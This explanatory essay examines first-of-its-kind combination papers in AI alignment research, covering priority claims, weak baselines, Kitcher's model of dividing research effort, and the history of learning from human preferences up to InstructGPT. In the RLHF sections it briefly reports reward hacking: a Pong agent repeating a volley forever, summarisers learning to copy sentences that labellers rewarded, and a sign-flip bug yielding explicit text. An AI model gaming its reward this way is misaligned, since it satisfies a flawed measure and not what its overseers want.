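# How First-of-Their-Kind Combination Papers Shape AI Alignment Research

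## What is a first-of-its-kind combination paper?

A first-of-its-kind combination paper, or first combination paper for short, is a research paper that applies an existing method in a setting where nobody has tried it and presents being first as a main contribution. AI alignment has many such papers, and their results are often weak.

AI alignment is the technical problem of ensuring that highly capable AI systems have goals and behaviour that people can accept, even when someone tries to make them misbehave or conditions differ from those in training. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats alignment as the core of AI safety, which also includes regulation, company procedures and other ways of preventing harm. Most counts of the literature use the wider term, AI safety.

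Alignment researchers often post a paper as a preprint before it is reviewed. Many then submit it to a large machine learning conference, such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The companies that build the largest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also publish their own reports. Much of the research also appears on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) calls central platforms for parts of the community.

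Anyone who searched only conference proceedings would have little idea who did what first. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort the papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. Only two had AI control as their main subject, meaning safeguards that should hold even if the model is working against them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an Arb Research survey that includes preprints and forum posts, lists 22 pieces of work on control in a single annual edition. The two sort papers by different rules, which explains some of the gap.

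A first-of-its-kind combination paper takes a method that other researchers have already described and used elsewhere, and applies it to a new task, model or problem. It includes a priority claim, a statement that nobody has done this before, and reports whatever happened.

People who study novelty in science make similar distinctions. In *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) separate new elements, such as a previously unseen virus, from new combinations of old elements, such as the computer mouse, which joined a trackball to electronics. They also describe a measure for computer science based on how a paper pairs a question with a method, and this pairing is what is new in a first combination paper. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) describes software that splits a research proposal into claims about its problem, methodology, resources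 and result. Authors can claim to be first with any of these four, so priority doesn't need to be a separate category.

The problem with "setting" is that it can be defined so narrowly that every paper counts as a first. A method already used to detect lies may be new for detecting lies about chemistry, or lies about chemistry in Portuguese.

### Being first and being right

Consider an abstract, invented for the purpose:

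> Active learning lets a model choose which examples people label. To the best of our knowledge, we are the first to use it to detect deceptive answers from language models. On 200 deceptive answers to quiz questions, our detector catches 128, while a detector trained on randomly chosen examples catches 122. Active learning is therefore a promising route to honest AI.

The priority claim is that nobody had used active learning to detect deceptive answers, which a literature search would test. The separate claim that the method works rests only on the numbers 128 and 122.

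Whether a paper was first and whether its method works are separate questions. If someone finds a forum post from two years earlier with the same experiment in it, the paper wasn't first, but its detector still catches just as many deceptive answers. If another group reruns the experiment many times and the lead of six answers disappears, the paper was still first, but as far as anyone can tell, its method doesn't help.

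The phrase "to the best of our knowledge" qualifies only the claim to be first. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which examines highly cited machine learning papers, describes it as a hedge in case the idea is not completely new. Readers will find the hedge hard to assess unless the authors also say where they looked for earlier work. The last sentence of the invented abstract has no comparable hedge, even though it draws a conclusion about honest AI from six quiz answers.

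Wording can also make the same work seem more novel. *RINI* (2026) includes a scale for how much novelty a claim asserts, regardless of whether the claim is true. Claims of ordinary application of a method, or of variation specific to a setting, rank near the bottom, and claims to be first rank at the top. So "we used active learning to detect deceptive answers" would score low, but adding "for the first time" could give the same experiment the highest score.

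Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, looked at 98,820 abstracts of journal articles that British universities had submitted for a national assessment, and found a novelty phrase in 17.5% of them. ChatGPT, scoring on a scale of one to four, rated these abstracts higher. In engineering, the physical sciences and mathematics, they scored 0.103 points higher for originality, with almost no difference for rigour (−0.009). The study shows only an association, so the articles may really have been more original. Kousha and Thelwall also describe an experiment that tested the effect of wording directly, in which M. Li and colleagues had language models rewrite 120 conference submissions to make their novelty claims bolder or more cautious. Bolder wording generally raised the scores that AI reviewers gave and cautious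 wording generally lowered them, though the effect varied from model to model.

### Four kinds of weak result

A result can be weak because it comes only from a toy task, the effect is small, the method does no better than a strong baseline, or there were too few runs to support a conclusion. These faults often occur together (the invented abstract has at least three of them), but each leaves a different question unanswered.

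A toy task is a simplified stand-in for the problem that people care about, like quiz questions in place of a model that is hiding something from its operators. A good score on a toy task doesn't show whether the method would work on the real problem. Toy tasks are common in some parts of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that most studies of safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward while trying to keep them from doing damage, test their methods in simulation. Silva found that 0.8% of safety papers draw on deployed systems. The other papers don't necessarily use toy tasks, because a test on a large commercial model can be quite realistic without involving its actual users. Researchers can't always avoid toy tasks, since much of alignment concerns systems that don't exist yet and failures that nobody would want to cause for real.

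If the active-learning detector led by three percentage points in experiment after experiment, that would be solid evidence of a modest improvement, but nobody would know whether a more refined version could do better. In alignment, it also matters what the detector still misses. Navaie argues that the remaining failures matter more than the average score, because one rare failure may be catastrophic. A three-point gain would be worth very little if it came only from catching easy lies and the detector were no better at catching dangerous ones.

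A baseline is the simpler or established method against which researchers compare a new one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines a strong baseline as one tuned with at least as much care and computing power as the new method. Researchers often fall short of this, and readers usually can't tell from the paper. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) examined research on models that learn from networks of linked items. It found that 67.1% of the papers analysed include at least one result for which another paper had already recorded a significantly better value with the same method. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two similar cases. McGreivy and Hakim found that 60 of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves certain equations faster than conventional numerical methods had understated how well the conventional methods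 do. Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers on improving the reasoning of language models by reinforcement learning and could not reproduce the gains, because the papers had reported scores for the models before this training that were too low.

How much can a strong baseline take away? Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a new deep learning method. They asked a language model to build a reasonable baseline for each task, on ordinary processors and within half an hour of running time. Their measure is the share of the published gain that the baseline recovers:

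(baseline score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

The trivial score is the score from a simple strategy, such as always guessing the most common answer. If guessing scores 50, the published method 90 and the baseline 88, the share is 38/40, or 95%. The median across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and on 12 of them the baseline matched or beat the published method. The tasks come from the physical and life sciences, so the numbers don't carry over to alignment, but there is no obvious reason why alignment researchers would avoid the same problem.

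When a method fails to beat a strong baseline, readers learn that this version didn't improve the score in this setting. The method may still use fewer resources or be easier to inspect, and a better version may perform better. If people had good reason to expect a gain, the finding is also a negative result, which can be valuable in itself.

Too few runs is probably the easiest of the four faults to fix. Training a model involves chance (the random starting values, the order of the examples), and so does testing one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues over 60,000 attempts at a standard set of programming problems, in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of two or three points, a common size for a claimed advance, could therefore be due to chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026),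 the researchers trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements. Accuracy varied more between those runs than with any change to data or training recipe that they tested, but the language the model reasoned in didn't change at all, so the number of runs needed depends on what is being measured.

If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of σ, and researchers run each of two methods n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If σ is two points and researchers run each method once, the standard error is 2.8 points, so a three-point lead could easily be luck. With eight runs each, the standard error falls to one point, and a three-point lead is unlikely to be luck. The invented abstract has a second source of noise, which is its small test set. With only 200 test answers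 and catch rates a little above 60%, the difference has a standard error of almost five points even without run-to-run variation, provided the two detectors make their mistakes independently, so readers can't tell from such a result whether there was any effect to explain.

### Why alignment produces so many of them

Alignment offers many chances to be first, partly because a field has far more possible pairings than it has methods or problems. A field with 30 methods and 20 open problems has 600 possible pairings, and each newly described problem adds 30 more. Older fields have already tried most of their obvious pairings, but alignment hasn't had time to. Silva counted 34 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%.

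Most methods in alignment research come from other fields. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh connect work on AI safety to control theory, reliability engineering and computer security. The *Shallow review* sorts the field into research agendas (sets of questions and methods that several people pursue together over years), some of which draw on game theory, complexity theory or learning theory. Neither source measures what share of methods is borrowed, so "most" is an impression, though a strong one. Borrowing is sensible because a known method comes with code, textbooks and people who understand it, and a newcomer can try it on a new problem in months.

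The same newness is partly why the results are weak. Nobody has worked in the setting before, so there is no well-tuned method to compare against. The authors have to build their own baseline, and they have little incentive to make it strong. Often there is no standard test either, so they create a small one.

Researchers benefit from publishing first. *On Publication Strategies* tells beginning scientists that the second publication looks like mere confirmation. A researcher with a modest result on a combination no one has published therefore has a strong incentive to publish now and lead with the claim to be first. Spending a year on stronger baselines risks losing that claim, the only thing about the paper that is certain to attract notice.

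### When has a first paper led somewhere?

A first combination paper has started a productive line of work if, within five years, at least two groups with no shared authors use the method in that setting to beat strong baselines, or if the method enters real use. This test doesn't depend on how exciting the paper looked.

Citations would be easier to count, but they measure attention. Researchers cite a paper because they built on it, because they refuted it, or because it was first and politeness requires a mention. The last reason is a particular problem here, because researchers keep citing a paper that claims to be first for as long as they work on the topic, whether or not its method ever worked.

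The two-group rule exists because authors tend to get good results from their own methods, and outside checks are scarce. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. When outside checks are this rare, a line of work may fail the two-group rule simply because no other group has tested it.

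Shared authorship is also a crude measure of independence. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines* examined 177 replication studies. In 117 of them, the team shared no authors with the original study and reported no contact with the original team. Another 44 shared no authors but had been in contact. The two-group rule would count both groups of studies as independent, which is lenient for a field as small as alignment, where people change employers and read each other's drafts.

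The thresholds of five years and two groups are choices, and ten years or three groups would also be defensible. Zhao and Zhang recall that Gregor Mendel's work on heredity waited 34 years for recognition, so it would have failed this test. But a longer window would leave more papers in a young field without a final result. Even with a five-year window, only papers from 2021 or earlier have had their full time as of December 2026, and more than nine in ten of the safety papers in Silva's count date from 2023 or later. Those newer papers can already pass the test, but they can't fail it until their five years are up.

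With this test, researchers can at least ask what share of all first combination papers, including the forgotten ones, lead to a productive line of work. They can't estimate this base rate from famous successes alone. Forgotten papers are hard to find, and publication bias keeps many failed attempts from becoming papers, since researchers are more likely to write up positive results and journals and conferences are more likely to accept them.

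## How can a weak paper change what others work on?

A paper can change what other researchers do without convincing any of them that its method works. Even if nobody trusts the six-answer lead of the active-learning detector in the invented abstract, the study can redirect a good deal of other people's time.

### Routes of influence

The simplest way is to name a problem. For example, people may have worried vaguely that models give answers they "know" to be false, and a paper gives them a definition to cite and a number to improve. The best-known case in AI safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), introduced no new method. According to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), it turned philosophical concerns about powerful AI into a technical agenda of five problems. These included reward hacking, where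 a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how people specified its goal, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people can't easily check. Nine years later, the recent surveys that Roytburg and Miller used to compile search terms for safety research still considered the same five problems, so researchers can evidently adopt a problem without any evidence about how to solve it.

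Code and test tasks are a more practical gift. Silva found that 93.8% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, meaning scores that a program can compute. A researcher who needs such a score can download the 200 quiz questions in an afternoon or spend months writing better ones. After a few groups have reported results on those questions, the next group more or less has to use them too, for comparison. The toy task can therefore outlive the method it came with. (Shared code also helped the spread of sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into more readable parts.)

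Students and people on short research fellowships need a topic they can finish in a few months, and a weak first paper gives them a nearly ideal one. The code exists, the question is clear, and the paper leaves more obvious next steps than a thorough one would, such as more runs, a larger model, or harder lies.

A paper can also justify a hire or a grant. An applicant who wants to study deception detectors can cite it to show that the topic exists and that experiments are feasible. Somebody hired to work on the topic then builds skills and a reputation in it, and may carry on even if the six quiz answers don't hold up. Silva describes something similar on a larger scale, arguing, without having measured it, that companies' safety frameworks determine which tests people build, and that the tests then shape which research can be funded and published.

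All of these effects draw people towards a topic, but a weak paper can also keep them away. Imagine a group that plans to test active learning properly, with 5,000 realistic examples and a well-tuned baseline. A reviewer may object that somebody has already done active learning for deception. If the first paper reported a failure, the group may be quicker to give up, even if the test set was too small to show anything. This effect is the hardest to study because experiments that were never run leave no record.

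### The priority rule

Researchers avoid second attempts because scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and very little to a team that finishes a week later. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about this custom in 1957, and it is now known as the priority rule.

Although the priority rule looks unfair and wasteful, Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends it as a way of spreading resources across research programmes to benefit society as much as possible. Rubin (2021), discussing this argument, notes that the resource the rule distributes is prestige. The rule suits cases where any success after the first adds little. Once one team has worked out the structure of a molecule, a second team that does the same adds almost nothing and would have been more useful on another problem. If coming second earns no prestige, a team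 that expects to come second has a reason to choose another problem from the start.

This defence doesn't apply well to weak first papers. The rule is supposed to reward the first *success*, but a weak paper is often only the first attempt. If the field gives full credit for an attempt, it discourages a second team from working on a problem that is still unsolved.

Later successes can also be very useful in alignment. If two groups build separate detectors that each miss 36% of deceptive answers, as the invented one did, and their mistakes are independent, only about 13% of deceptive answers get past both. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap more, so the benefit would be smaller, but seldom zero. Even a plain repetition is useful in a field where so few papers can cite an outside check.

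### How many teams should follow?

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asked how a scientific community should divide itself between rival methods. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models, and everybody agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance. Being rational, they all choose crystallography. Kitcher writes that "they are still working on the problem," because only model-building could have solved it.

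A small example shows the size of the effect. Ten teams can work on method A, which has a 0.6 chance of being workable, or on method B, which has a 0.3 chance. If a method is workable, each team on it succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If it isn't, nobody on it succeeds. With *a* teams on A and *b* teams on B, the expected number of methods that somebody gets to work is

0.6 × (1 − 0.7^*a*) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7^*b*)

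| Teams on A | Teams on B | Expected working methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.75 |

The tenth team on A adds less than 0.01, because if A is workable, one of the other nine has almost certainly shown it. The first team on B adds 0.09. Kitcher derived a formula for the best split when returns diminish in this way, and with these numbers it gives 5.97 teams on A.

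No team has an obvious reason to move, though. Any one team has an 18% chance of success with A and a 9% chance with B, so ten teams that each look only at those odds will all choose A.

Kitcher argues that ambition can help spread teams across methods. Suppose the teams care only about a prize, and everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. The tenth team on A then has a chance of about 5.8%. It would have a 9% chance alone on B, so it moves. A second team gains by following it (from 6.4% to 7.7%), but a third would lose. The teams settle with eight on A and two on B, and the expected number of working methods is 0.72. Self-interest alone thus achieves more than three-quarters of the gain from the best split.

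Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both work. If their chances of working are instead independent, a field that needs only one working method gains much less from dividing its researchers. The chance of finding at least one is 0.58 with everyone on A and about 0.64 with the six–four split.

A weak first paper can bring method B to other teams' attention, but it may also make B look far better than it is. Suppose B's real chance of being workable is 0.03, but an oversold result leads four teams to treat it as 0.3 and switch from A. The expected number of working methods falls from 0.58 to 0.55, a small loss compared with the gain of 0.17 when the paper is right about B. This difference is probably the best argument for tolerating weak first papers, but it exists only because the last four teams on A were contributing so little.

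The argument is weaker when there are fewer teams. With two teams, putting both on A gives a higher total (0.31) than splitting them (0.27). With four, moving one team to B raises the total only from 0.46 to 0.48. Some alignment topics may have about that few teams. Silva found 14 papers with scheming and deception as their main subject at ten conferences in six years, although much of the work appears elsewhere.

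Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of people before they yield much. A single team that switches to such a method achieves nothing, so nobody switches, even when the field would do better divided between methods. His remedy is for a laboratory head to switch and bring the graduate students along. In alignment, a large company team or a fellowship programme could move people in the same way, but it could just as easily move twenty people onto a bad idea because of one weak paper.

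### Pursuing an idea without accepting it

The four teams on method B can be right to work on it without believing in it, even if they all agree that A is twice as likely to be workable. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it, or working to develop it, in 1977. Kitcher adds that a lone researcher who wants to end up with true beliefs has little reason to pursue the less likely idea. Pursuing it becomes reasonable only because other people are already working on the likelier one.

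A lead of six quiz answers could be enough reason for one team to spend a month on active learning, but not for a company to rely on the detector. When authors call a method "a promising route to honest AI", readers can't tell whether they mean that it's worth trying or that it already works.

Kitcher gives two historical cases that bear on how long anyone should keep pursuing an idea that hasn't worked. Joseph Priestley kept defending the phlogiston theory of combustion, which was wrong, after nearly every other chemist had abandoned it. Alexander du Toit kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown it was impossible, and he turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks both men served their fields. It helps that there were so few of them, since a handful of stubborn people do a science very little harm.

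Kevin Zollman studied the timing with a formal model in 2010. The scientists in his model learn from one another's results, and if information reaches everyone quickly, an unlucky run of early results can make the whole group drop a good theory. Limiting the information or giving the scientists extreme starting beliefs helps, because either one keeps the group considering several theories for longer. Doing both works badly because the group stays divided and never settles on the truth. Zollman concludes, in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that diversity should last long enough to prevent hasty rejection but not so long that it "hinder[s] the convergence to one action."

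Later work suggests that the point isn't limited to his model. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* brings together mechanisms that improve group decisions, including individual inertia, noisy communication and sparse social networks. It argues that many of them work by keeping a variety of solutions under consideration while the group moves towards agreement.

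Alignment researchers share results quickly, through preprints and two busy forums. If Zollman's model applies here, they should worry about the first test of a new combination, which everyone may see within days and few people will repeat. An unlucky result could lead researchers to drop a good method, while a lucky one could draw in too many people, whose grants and reputations may then make it awkward to leave. We can't tell from the model which of these happens more often in alignment.

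### Where the models fit alignment badly

Kitcher assumes that when a method delivers an answer, everyone can see whether it is correct. That is reasonable for a molecule, but a lie detector that does well on quiz questions may fail against a model that is trying to evade it, and nobody may notice. Sending more teams then makes a false success more likely. If method B is useless but each team has a 10% chance of a result that looks like success, four teams have a 34% chance of producing at least one.

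The teams in his model also know the odds. Real alignment researchers don't have a 0.6 and a 0.3 to compare, and much of what they do know about the odds comes from the weak papers themselves. Kitcher replies that precise probabilities are an idealisation, and that scientists do have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded. Michael Weisberg, who with Ryan Muldoon has criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models, instead treats research approaches as points on a landscape that scientists have to learn by exploring, in the project description *Division of Cognitive Labor*. In that model, even a poor result is useful, as long as the authors accurately report what they found and where.

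Kitcher's model assumes a fixed number of teams, which he admits is unreasonable and which is certainly wrong for a field that has grown as fast as AI safety. A newcomer who takes up method B hasn't necessarily left method A, so a weak first paper may take nothing away from existing work. But the newcomer has still left other work, perhaps on a more useful problem in another field.

Some teams' papers also get far more attention than others'. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. For safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities,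 even though the data left out about 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on learning from human preferences. Some company papers may be better, but a weak first-of-its-kind paper from OpenAI will probably change what more people work on than the same experiment from an unknown student would.

### Shifts in topics and communities

If first papers redirect a whole field, its mix of topics should change over time, and the mix in AI safety has changed a lot. By Silva's count, work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The combined share of three groups of topics, mostly about attacking, testing or constraining models, rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the theory of what goal-directed systems are like, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

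The percentages for 2020 are based on only 34 papers. Agent foundations grew from six papers to about eight, and its share fell because the rest of the field grew faster. Interpretability's share also fell, even as it went from 19 papers to more than 400. Very little of the shift can come from researchers abandoning one topic for another.

Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them using keywords and a language model, and mapped co-authorship among people with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of co-authorship ties are within safety or within ethics. They also report that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random.

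The division is real but less complete than 83.1% suggests. That figure fits the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if it excludes ties to authors whose papers matched both sets of search terms. Such authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few well-connected people link the two fields, since the top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. The share is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from the network's structure rather than from which authors work on safety or ethics.

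The two studies also define safety differently. Silva checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety and found that only 27.3% met the narrower definition in *Whose Safety?*. Most of the others fell under reliability or general machine learning.

A divided field could make false claims to be first more common, because safety researchers may not know what ethics researchers have already tried. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data can't show whether this happens, since people read work by authors they have never written with.

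Neither study shows that first papers caused the change in topics or the separation between the communities. Silva links the growth of attack and safeguard research to the release of chat models. The timing fits, since safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after millions of people had begun using such models. Strauss and colleagues attribute companies' focus on alignment and testing to commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk, but they don't test that explanation either. Finding out how much a particular first paper contributed would require checking what later authors took from it and whether they were working on the problem before it appeared.

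## How did learning from human preferences become standard practice?

Companies that build chatbots routinely train them on people's choices between possible answers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the clearest case in alignment of an idea becoming widely used after a weak first result. Researchers had tried it on small control problems by 2012 and applied it to video games and simulated robots in 2017. In 2019 they applied it to language models with rather poor results, but less than three years later it was part of a commercial product.

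The method suits goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, such as a helpful answer or a graceful backflip. Most people can look at two attempts and pick the better one.

### From choices to rewards

Researchers begin by having the system produce two outputs and asking a person which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than they gave scores. The researchers then fit a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each output, so that the differences between these numbers predict the human choices. The formula for the prediction is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

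P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31, and training moves the two rewards slightly further apart. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training moves them together almost three times as strongly. When 73% of people prefer A, these adjustments balance at a gap of one point. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction because only the gap matters, so researchers fix the average reward at a convenient value, usually zero.

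In the last step, reinforcement learning, the system produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. People don't have to look at most of these outputs, so a few thousand human choices can guide a very long training run.

The scores are only trustworthy for outputs similar to the ones that people compared. With language models, researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

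R(y) = r(y) − β × ln(π(y)/ρ(y))

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y under the model in training, ρ(y) is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has a reward of 2, training has made it 20 times as likely, and β is 0.1, then the penalty is 0.3 and the reward after the penalty is 1.7.

### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues openly built on earlier work in preference learning, following the basic approach of *APRIL* (2012), by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag. *APRIL* dealt with small problems, such as controlling a system with four degrees of freedom, and its reward was a simple function of hand-coded features. Wilson and colleagues tested a similar method in 2012, but only on simulated human choices.

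The new step in 2017 was combining learning from human preferences with deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks and needs no hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between two video clips, each one or two seconds long. On eight simulated robot tasks, about 700 choices produced results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the system receives the true score. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 choices, which took people less than an hour to make.

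The system did less well on the seven Atari games, even with 5,500 choices. Training with human feedback beat the ordinary method on Enduro, a driving game, but the system never learned to pass the first level of Qbert. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run, and an author supplied the feedback for two of the robot tasks. The tasks were also far from anything people wanted an AI system to do.

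The paper claims to offer "the first evidence that these techniques can be economically scaled up" to the best reinforcement learning systems of the day. That claim is narrow, and the costs support it. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage. Apart from a few demonstrations like the backflip, the paper left open whether the method would help with goals that are hard to specify.

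One side experiment foreshadowed later problems. In it, a program replaced the human judges and picked the clip with the higher true score. When the researchers collected its choices only at the start of training, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the system learned to pursue only that part.

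### Language models that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They present the combination of pretrained language models and preference learning as their contribution, but their abstract and conclusion don't say outright that it is the first. They also cite concurrent work by Böhm and colleagues, who likewise learned a reward for summaries from human ratings. The paper therefore claims priority much less strongly than most first combination papers do.

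Learning from human preferences worked for teaching a model style. People picked the best of four continuations 5,000 times. After training on these choices, the model wrote cheerful or vividly descriptive text that people preferred to the original model's in 86% to 88% of cases.

Summaries were the harder test, for which the researchers used 60,000 choices per task. The paper calls the resulting models "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, though they skipped greetings and other preamble. People preferred a simple baseline, which copies the first three sentences of the text, over the models' summaries by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

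The same people preferred the copying model to summaries written by humans, 96% to 4% on Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a warning about the labellers (the people paid to make the choices). The instructions penalised inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Some labellers also seem to have used copying as a quick check that a summary was true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each of two models themselves, and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written examples.

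The labelling had deeper problems. The researchers collected choices continuously while the model was training, so by the time they caught a careless labeller, some of the bad data had already gone into the reward model. On Reddit summaries, researchers and labellers picked the same one of four options only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Results were also noisy, and repeating runs with human labellers was expensive. A model trained on 60,000 choices lost to one trained on 30,000, by 60% to 40%. In one run, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the drift penalty. Because labellers gave sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned overnight to write nothing else.

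Ziegler and colleagues called their results "mixed", blamed data quality, and said they would collect data in batches next time.

### What changed in a year

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) followed up on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) and shared six of its eight authors.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
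|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained with feedback | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
| Human choices | 60,000 per task, best of four | about 65,000, better of two |
| Data collection | Continuous, during training | Large batches, between training runs |
| Contact with labellers | Through a contractor | Direct training, shared chat room, regular feedback |
| Labeller–researcher agreement | 38% (25% by chance) | 77% (50% by chance) |
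| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Usually a general language model | A model already trained to summarise |

This time the results were strong. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only on examples, 43% of the time. After a correction for the extra length of its summaries, the best feedback model was still preferred about 65% of the time. It also summarised news articles well, although it had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts.

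The number of human choices had hardly grown, so data volume can't explain the improvement. Labeller quality probably explains much of it. The two teams' agreement figures aren't directly comparable because chance agreement differs. Measured as a share of the possible agreement beyond chance, agreement between labellers and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54, while agreement among researchers stayed almost the same (0.48 and 0.46). The task was therefore about as ambiguous as before, but the labellers had come to judge it much as the researchers did.

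A second sign of this is the change in how labellers rated copied text. In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary 97% of the time, but the 2020 labellers rated simple copying poorly on posts from the same collection. The 2020 team had also filtered the posts and limited summary length, which may account for part of the reversal.

Model size also mattered. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the data added about 1.1. Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters is a little over three doublings, which would add five or six points, and a larger model also writes better summaries to begin with. Nobody trained the larger models on the 2019 labels, so the effect of model size can't be separated cleanly from the effect of the labels.

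The team spent thousands of hours of labeller time on comparisons but couldn't afford an equal amount of carefully written example summaries to use as a baseline. The models trained on examples learned from summaries written by Reddit users instead. Some of the advantage of the models trained on comparisons may therefore come from careful human work of any kind, and not from reinforcement learning.

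### Requests from real users

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from one task to almost any task. They describe their work as a direct application of RLHF, using requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's service. About 40 screened contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine model answers to each request. Ranking uses labellers' time efficiently because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs for the Bradley–Terry formula.

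The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had up to 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred even the smallest, with 1.3 billion, to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, though GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it had not been trained to follow instructions. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt, and 73% of the time against a model trained on the labellers' own example answers. On tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

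InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it readily accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories from unnamed experts. Ouyang and colleagues called the method "a promising direction", though they had much stronger evidence than authors often have when they use that phrase.

InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's service for developers in January 2022, after more than a year of testing with customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. A footnote adds that the deployed versions used the same feedback data but a slightly different training method. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported the change with the caveat that the model was "far from fully aligned". ChatGPT followed in November,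 and OpenAI said it had trained the model with RLHF.

### Where the method stands now

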